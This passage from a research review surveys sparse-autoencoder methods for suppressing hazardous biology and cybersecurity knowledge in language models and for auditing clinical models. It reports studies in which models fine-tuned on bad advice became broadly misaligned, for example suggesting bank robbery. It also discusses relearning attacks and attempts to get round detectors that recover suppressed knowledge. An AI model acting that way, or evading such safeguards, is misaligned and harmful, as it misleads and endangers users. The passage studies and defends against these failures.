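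They also tested whether the features' directions mattered by keeping the selected features as the trigger but pushing the activation along the directions of randomly chosen features. This was much less effective on Gemma-2 2B, so the directions mattered there. On gemma-2b-it, the random directions lowered the score just as much. In that model, the biology features may have served mainly to determine when to intervene, and almost any large change to the activation may have been enough to spoil the answer.

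The scores partly measure test-taking skill. The longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP biology questions. Farrell and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options, which left 172 for gemma-2b-it. That model still got 39 of them right in every order when the prompt showed only the options. After RMU, it chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%, so a score near 25% can come from mostly picking one letter.

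### Intervening only when a text looks hazardous

A fixed clamp also acts on harmless text that activates a selected feature. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried two stricter triggers on the base version of Gemma-2 2B. "Clamp Prime" clamps the selected features only when their activation exceeds a small threshold. "Refusal Clamp" checks ten hazard-related features and, when any of them exceeds 0.05, clamps a different feature, which Neuronpedia describes as related to refusal, to −500.

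| Method | WMDP biology | Selected MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two columns into one score, on which Refusal Clamp narrowly beats RMU, by 0.823 to 0.807. But it does 4.8 points worse than RMU on MMLU and 4.3 points better on WMDP, so someone who cares more about ordinary competence would choose RMU. The name "Refusal Clamp" may also mislead, because pushing a refusal feature to a large negative value should make refusals *less* likely. The method probably works by disrupting the model. In a small test with adversarial prompts, the model did write gibberish, as did the RMU model.

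*Dynamic SAE Guardrails*, the method that Muhamed and colleagues developed, judges the whole text before it changes anything. It computes

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{tokens on which at least one selected feature is active}}{\text{all tokens in the text}}$$

and intervenes if $\rho$ exceeds a threshold, usually one that 95% of the retain texts stay below. Suppose the threshold is 0.20. A 40-token question with selected features active on 12 tokens has a $\rho$ of 0.30, so the method clamps every selected feature on every token. With 6 such tokens, $\rho$ is 0.15, and the model runs exactly as it normally would.

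Muhamed and colleagues tested the assistant version of Gemma-2 2B on the 522 biology questions that the unmodified model got right in all 24 orders of the answer options. Accuracy fell from 100% to 29.6% with their method, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the fixed clamp. All three methods kept at least 99% accuracy on MMLU questions selected in the same way. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table above, which count every question. They may also slightly overstate how well all three methods work, since the paper reports the settings with the lowest WMDP score among those that met the MMLU requirement.

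The whole-text check accounts for much of the improvement over the fixed clamp. Without it, clamp values beyond −100 still suppressed the hazardous answers but also lowered MMLU accuracy.

The method also needs few examples. With between 20% and 80% of the usual forget and retain texts, accuracy on the biology questions stayed below 40%, while RMU's results varied erratically. Muhamed and colleagues also tried selecting features without any texts, by searching Neuronpedia's descriptions for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and taking 20 features for each. This version also beat RMU, although they still had to try several thresholds to find one that worked. Features that match the word "Biology" may well respond to biology in general, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a side effect.

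### Ordinary microbiology and defensive security

For the biology experiments, Muhamed and colleagues used MMLU questions on history, geography, computer science and human ageing. For the cybersecurity experiments, they replaced computer science with biology. Both sets therefore left out the subjects closest to the suppressed field, so a hospital can't tell from an accuracy of 99% whether the model can still answer questions about infection control.

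Suppressing a field's dangerous knowledge would probably damage useful knowledge too. In one version of the WMDP paper, Li, Pan and colleagues tested CUT, a close relative of RMU, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model kept its scores in college biology and college computer science, but its scores in virology and computer security fell sharply. Doctors and network defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The researchers suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. Run-time clamping would suit this arrangement because the provider could switch the clamp off for approved users without maintaining a second model.

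False alarms matter even when a question is about an unrelated field. If 5% of ordinary texts exceed the threshold that triggers suppression, suppression would interfere with about 500 of 10,000 harmless questions similar to those texts.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of nearby knowledge. The method selects features that are much more active on forget texts than on retain texts, then fine-tunes the model to weaken these features on forget texts while keeping its activations on retain texts close to their original values. The change is in the weights, so it remains when someone downloads the model. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous questions and on ordinary high school and college questions in the same field.

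| Model and field | Hazardous: original | RMU | CRISP | Ordinary: original | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 68.3% | 34.5% | 30.9% | 76.8% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2 2B, biology | 55.3% | 27.8% | 29.7% | 55.3% | 48.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, computing | 41.0% | 33.7% | 29.4% | 54% | 55% | 53% |
| Gemma-2 2B, computing | 33.9% | 28.7% | 27.3% | 39% | 36% | 38% |

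In biology, CRISP preserves ordinary knowledge clearly better than RMU. In computing, the differences on ordinary questions are only two points, which is weak evidence because the whole-number scores suggest a test of only about 100 questions. The ordinary questions also come from general courses, not from virology or computer security, where CUT did the most damage.

Suppressing a field's knowledge can also make a model's writing less fluent, which multiple-choice scores don't measure. Ashuach and colleagues had a language model rate the fluency of texts on biological topics, including harmless ones such as genetics, on a scale from 0 to 2. The Llama model's average fell from 1.24 to 0.77 with CRISP and to 0.56 with RMU. Such a model could answer a student's exam questions correctly but explain the answers in a way that is hard to follow.

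Some of the selected features also had misleading descriptions. Neuronpedia described one as related to flowers, but it was also active on text about viral replication. Another, labeled as related to financial crises, was active on text about poisoning and terrorism. Selecting features by description alone, as in the experiment without texts, would miss both.

### Declining to answer

The newest feature-based method, from *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), uses features only to detect a forbidden topic and doesn't try to remove the model's knowledge of it. For each feature, the method records how often it is active in the response so far, its highest strength, and its highest strength in the first 64 tokens. A linear classifier combines these numbers, and if its score passes a threshold, the reply becomes "I don't know".

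On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0% on a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 32.2% to 0% on a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points, respectively. A score of 0% can't come from forgetting, since a model that had never learned the material would still guess right a quarter of the time. Declining to answer may be what a provider wants, but the method should then be compared with other topic filters, such as a classifier applied to the text or the raw activations. The paper compares it only with fine-tuning methods.

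The features helped explain some of the detector's mistakes. Li, Duan and colleagues traced several false alarms to features for style, which showed that the detector had partly learned the format of its training data. One of these features responded to confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget examples but have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) presents another method that works while the model runs, by redirecting its activations. In Zephyr-7B, the model that Li, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned with CUT, the method lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5% and on MMLU by less than a point. CUT had lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 24.9% and on MMLU by 1.5 points. Fine-tuning may therefore have little advantage on these measures for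 a provider that controls the running model.

### Suppressed or removed?

Strictly, unlearning should produce a model indistinguishable from one trained without the forget texts. Clamping doesn't attempt this. The original weights still contain the knowledge, and anyone who has them can run the model without the clamp, as both Farrell and colleagues and Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge. Clamping can therefore protect a model only if users access it through a provider's service.

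Changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is removed. Li, Pan and colleagues found that simple probes recovered almost none of the suppressed answers from a model's activations after CUT, which suggests that CUT did more than make the model refuse to answer. But they report that it doesn't prevent an open model from relearning the material. Farrell and colleagues cite an analysis in which one simple change to a model's activations restored a significant part of what RMU had suppressed. Ashuach and colleagues say that traces of the knowledge may also remain after CRISP. They leave the question of whether it resists deliberate extraction to future work.

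Muhamed and colleagues tested relearning by fine-tuning Gemma-2 2B on the WMDP biology questions for ten passes. They assumed an attacker who can fine-tune the model through a provider's service but can't remove the clamp.

| Protection | Accuracy during fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| RMU alone | rose quickly, and ended above that of the fine-tuned unprotected model |
| Clamp when answering | rose gradually |
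| Clamp during fine-tuning | near guessing for about six passes, then recovered |
| Clamp at both stages | near guessing for about seven passes |
| RMU, plus clamp when answering | near guessing throughout |

Run-time clamping slowed relearning, and combining it with RMU worked best. But the attacker trained on the same questions used to test the model, so a rising score could reflect newly memorised answers as well as recovered knowledge. Fine-tuning on half the questions and testing on the other half would separate the two, because the model could improve on unseen questions only if it still had the knowledge or could infer the answers from what it had just learned.

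Li, Duan and colleagues report stronger resistance. Accuracy never rose above 0.25% after up to 64 attempts at each question, reworded prompts or further fine-tuning. However, the detector stayed in place throughout, so these tests measure how hard it is to bypass. The model behind it still contains all the knowledge it had before. These feature-based experiments also used only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. A larger model could have more ways to reach the same answer, including deriving it from ordinary biology that no one would want to suppress.

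## What can an audit of a professional model learn from its features?

An auditor checks whether a model relies on something it should not, such as a patient's race when it assesses pain. The auditor can often test this without looking inside the model, by changing the race in a note and comparing the answers. Features are worth the extra work only if they reveal problems that such tests would miss or find later. In the published cases, features were most useful for suggesting what to test. They were much less reliable for measuring how much a bias affects realistic decisions, or for removing it.

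### Race in hospital notes

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied the assistant versions of Gemma-2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 features. They took MIMIC-III discharge summaries for adults who reported their race as Black or white, and trained a classifier to predict race from each feature's highest activation in a summary. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. In both models, the feature with the largest weight was one for African-American ethnicity. That feature alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

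Neuronpedia's descriptions were a poor guide to what activates features in hospital notes. One feature described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart valve replacements, and another, described as being about highways, was active on "bypass" and other terms for blood flow. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new descriptions from clinical text.

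The race feature was active on "African American" and on some conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But it was also active on cocaine use, gunshot wounds, imprisonment and altercations with the police. A feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, showed a similar pattern. An auditor could get the idea of asking about violence from the feature's examples, but would have to think of it unaided if they only edited patients' race.

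Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened the feature while the models read 500 accounts of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Strengthening features for white patients changed the share by −1 point in the 2B model and +9 in the 9B model. The prompt required the models to state the patient's race first, and 78 to 100% of the outputs named the race the researchers had steered towards, but the models' explanations of their answers never mentioned race.

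The written explanations were therefore a poor guide to what changed the answers. The experiment is weaker evidence of racial bias, because a feature that is active on violence and arrests could make the model predict belligerence whatever the patient's race. The comparison with white patients doesn't rule this out, since a feature for white patients may lack the link to violence. The features for white patients also came from later layers, because Ahsan and Wallace found none in the middle layers that responded only to white as a race. They also chose the steering strength partly by how often it produced a "yes". Writing "African-American" or "white" into the same 500 texts would have tested the effect of race alone.

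### A bias that appears in the answers but not in the features

Ahsan and Wallace did edit the text for a set of more realistic tasks. The models judged from a patient's notes whether the patient was at risk of a condition, or decided whether to offer pain relief in 100 cases where every patient should receive it. The researchers compared the scores for Black and white versions of the same case:

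$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Black})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{Black})} - \log\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{white})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{white})}$$

They then switched off seven race-related features in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model.

| Task | Model | Δ before | Effect of switching off race features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of cocaine abuse | 2B | +0.15 | none |
| Risk of high blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | +0.18 | 0.03 smaller |
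| Risk of uterine fibroids | 9B | +0.51 | 0.05 smaller |
| Pain relief | 2B | +0.17 | none |
| Pain relief | 9B | −0.20 | none |

All five differences were statistically significant. If the model outputs "yes" for a white patient half the time, a Δ of 0.51 raises that to 62% for a Black patient, and a Δ of 0.15 to 54%. For pain relief, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

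Adding an instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tasks, although it over-corrected for cocaine abuse. Switching off features worked better only in a simpler task, in which the models invented patients. The 2B model made 88% of patients with a history of cocaine abuse Black. The share fell to 64% with an instruction to avoid stereotypes and to 46% with the race feature switched off. (Whether 46% is fair depends on how common the condition is in each group.)

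Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is concentrated in a few features when a model generates a fictional patient, but mixed with clinical concepts when it reads a long note. In the realistic tasks, no single race feature changed the score by more than about 0.07. An auditor who looked only at those features might have concluded that the models hardly used race, but editing the notes showed that they did.

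### Models trained on bad professional advice

Fine-tuning a model in one field can also cause problems outside that field. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct answers did not behave this way. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, and subtle errors are harder for auditors to spot in training data.

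Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring each feature's average strength before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that might elicit harmful answers. They steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that had increased most, out of a dictionary of 2.1 million, and kept ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

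The top features separated misaligned models from aligned ones even on a single prompt. The feature ranking used nine of the misaligned models, so this result is more informative for the others. Wang and colleagues also report that the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed a problem with a training procedure before their tests of the model's answers did. This is the strongest published claim that an auditor can detect problems earlier from features than from outputs.

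*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reproduced much of this in four open models trained on bad medical, legal or computer-security advice. It compared each model with a twin trained on good advice from the same field, to cancel out changes due only to the subject. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time, and the twins at most 0.4%. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules became stronger, while features for refusal and empathy became weaker.

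About a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected by description caused misalignment when strengthened. One feature in Gemma 3 27B caused misalignment in 62% of answers, more than any of the fine-tuning had. As a control, they steered three of the models with random features from the 200 that had increased most in each field. These caused misalignment in 0.06 to 0.20% of answers on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the selected features. Three of the four effective features in Llama also matched ones that Arditi and Chen had found in 2025 by a different method, although both teams used the same dictionary. The replication covers the effects of strengthening or weakening the features, but not the claim about early warning.

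However, an auditor can't treat every large change in a feature as a sign of misalignment. Most of the 200 features had no apparent connection with misalignment, and many concerned the structure of a conversation or single tokens. How much a feature increased didn't predict its effect in steering. The method also needs an earlier version of the model or a well-trained counterpart for comparison, which a hospital that buys a finished product is unlikely to have.

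### Rewording a question can reverse the answer

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested whether models that read chest X-rays give the same answer when someone rephrases the question. It paired 26,850 questions with 92,856 rewordings. Across nine models, 3% to 37% of the rewordings reversed a yes-or-no answer.

Researchers collected 158 cases in which rewording a question reversed MedGemma-4B's yes-or-no answer, then looked for features that changed between the two wordings. Feature 3818 at layer 17 was often among those that changed most. It seems to respond to formal phrasing, since its activation strength was 312 on "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 on "Big heart?". Removing the feature's change from the reworded question's activation undid 45% of the shift in the yes-or-no score on average and restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. The researchers then compared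 switching the feature off for every question with rewriting every question in one standard form.

| Method | Questions with a reversed answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature switched off | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Standard wording | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

The feature plausibly explains some of the reversals, which the answers alone would not. As a remedy, though, standard wording achieves two-thirds of the improvement with about half the loss of accuracy, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

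The paper wrongly describes MedGemma-4B as built on Gemma 2. Its appendix names the dictionary as gemma-scope-2-4b-it, which belongs to a Gemma 3 model (the "2" is the number of the dictionary release), and Vaidyanathan and colleagues also list Gemma 3 as MedGemma's base model. The dictionary therefore suits the model despite the error. A more serious problem is that the paper follows "Feature 3818" through seven layers to show that it peaks at layer 17. A feature number identifies a feature only within one layer's dictionary, so the comparison doesn't support the choice of layer.

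A model may answer consistently without using the X-ray. On one set of questions, MedGemma-27B reversed its answer less often than the 4B model (9.4% compared with 18.2%). But when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the larger model gave the same answer on 85% of questions, compared with 66% for the smaller one. It is unclear which model is more consistent, because in the paper's main results for the same X-ray collection, the larger model reversed its answer more often (10.6% compared with 6.7%). The blank-image test is still worth running, and it doesn't require features.

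### Missing knowledge or the wrong answer format?

When a model gives wrong answers, an auditor needs to find out whether the model lacks the relevant information or contains it but doesn't express it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe an extreme case. They asked II-Medical-8B to choose each note's diagnostic chapter from seventeen lettered options. It gave the same letter for about 98% of notes and was right 6.2% of the time, which is close to chance. But just before it answered, its activations separated the true chapter from the others more clearly than those of any other model they tested.

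The injection described earlier more than doubled the correct letter's probability, raising it by 0.073 from 0.062, while random directions added 0.016. (The paper reports the gain beyond random directions as "roughly thirty-five times" the random effect, but its own figures give about 3.6 times.) The activations suggest that the answer format is at fault, whereas the accuracy score alone would suggest that the model can't recognise diagnoses. However, the notes included the diagnosis, so the model may only have read it there. Letting the model write the chapter's name in words would be a simpler test of the format.

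The same question arises in triage, which sorts patients by urgency. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* traces triage failures to output formatting. An auditor could check this in another model by requesting each decision both as a letter and in free text. If the model recommends emergency care in free text but picks the letter for staying at home, the format caused the error. If both answers are wrong, the auditor could check whether the activations separate urgent cases from the rest. Even a clear separation might reflect only words such as "chest pain", so it wouldn't prove that the model recognised the urgency.

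### Professional roles and clinicians' preferences

Companies often instruct a model to act as a specialist. In the experiment described earlier, where a matching role improved accuracy on the chapter task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured the models' activations. On all ten models, a role that matched the note's field moved the activations further along the true chapter's direction than a mismatched role did. On Qwen3-8B, a randomly chosen specialty had no detectable effect. Because mismatched roles did little harm to accuracy, the researchers conclude that the models rely on their own clinical concepts rather than the assigned role.

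A simpler explanation for the shift in activations is that a word like "cardiologist" probably points along the circulatory direction by itself, regardless of how the model interprets the patient's case. The size of the shift also depends on where the auditor measures it. On Qwen3.5-27B, it was 3.5 times as large when the prompt lacked the standard chat formatting, so an auditor who reads only the last token of a chat prompt could underestimate a role's influence.

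Vaidyanathan and colleagues then tested whether activations could predict which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered questions about muscles, bones and joints with no role, a matching role and a mismatched role. The two raters described earlier compared the answers without knowing which role the model had been given. Before the ratings began, the researchers predicted that the raters would prefer the answer during which the musculoskeletal direction was more active relative to the other chapters' directions.

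| Pairs of answers | Judgments, excluding ties | Correct predictions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 194 | 55.7% | 0.13 |
| Half with the largest activation gaps | 97 | 66.0% | 0.002 |
| Quarter with the largest activation gaps | 50 | 76.0% | 0.0003 |

Over all pairs, the predictions were not significantly better than chance. They did better where the gap was large, but the p-values overstate the certainty of this result because they assume independent judgments, although both raters judged the same pairs and all the pairs came from only 38 cases. The paper's planned analysis also splits the results by type of comparison and by model, and doesn't mention the size of the gap. The raters agreed only moderately, making the same choice in 58% of comparisons.

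The roles alone would have predicted the preferences better. Always choosing the answer with no role over the other two, and the matching role over the mismatched one, would have been right for 127 of the 194 judgments, or 65%. This ranking was chosen with hindsight, but it shows that the activations should be compared with a simple baseline. Another baseline could be a count of musculoskeletal terms in each answer. One rater complained that the mismatched role brought blood disorders into an answer about knee replacement, and a word count might detect that just as well.

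### An audit procedure

These cases suggest starting an audit with the model's answers, then using its features to find more things to test. Suppose a hospital suspects that a model's advice on pain relief depends on patients' insurance.

1. **Define the problem.** The auditor decides in advance which decisions should not depend on insurance and how large a difference would matter. This takes clinical judgment for a factor like race, because some conditions really are more common in some groups.
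2. **Edit the notes.** The auditor creates pairs of notes that differ only in insurance and compares the answers, using several wordings of the question and more than one answer format.
3. **Search for features.** The auditor looks for features that separate insured from uninsured patients, has them described again from hospital notes, and checks what else activates them.
4. **Turn surprises into new tests.** If an insurance feature is also active on missed appointments, the auditor adds a missed appointment to some notes and checks whether the advice changes.
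5. **Intervene.** The auditor switches off the suspected features during the real task and compares the result with switching off similar features and with an instruction in the prompt. Accuracy needs checking each time.
6. **Repeat after every update.** The auditor runs the old and new versions on the same prompts and steers with the features that changed, since a large change may be harmless.

Suppose the answer changes in 24 of 400 pairs, and 20 of those changes disadvantage the uninsured patient. If insurance had no systematic effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.15% of the time, so the model probably relies on insurance. If switching off the insurance feature leaves 19 of the 20 changes in place, the model must be using the information mainly in some other way, and the auditor has strong evidence of bias but has not found its cause.

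A hospital can test any model by editing notes and comparing the model's answers. Working with features requires the model's activations and a suitable dictionary, so only the provider can do it for a closed commercial model. Metzger and colleagues estimate that computing for one dictionary costs about $1,000 to $4,000, and that trying several settings can easily cost more than $10,000.

### Why an audit can't certify that a model is unbiased

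A model may use information about a patient's insurance even if an audit finds no feature for it. The dictionary may lack such a feature, or the model may spread the information over many features that each have little effect. The model may also rely on a substitute that nobody thought to check, such as the patient's postcode.

Testing the answers gives an upper limit on how common the problem is. If the answer doesn't change in any of 300 edited pairs, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate for similar cases is below about 1%. In a hospital that makes 50,000 such decisions a year, the problem could still affect up to about 500 of them. An auditor can't calculate a similar limit from features, because nobody knows what share of a model's concepts a dictionary contains.
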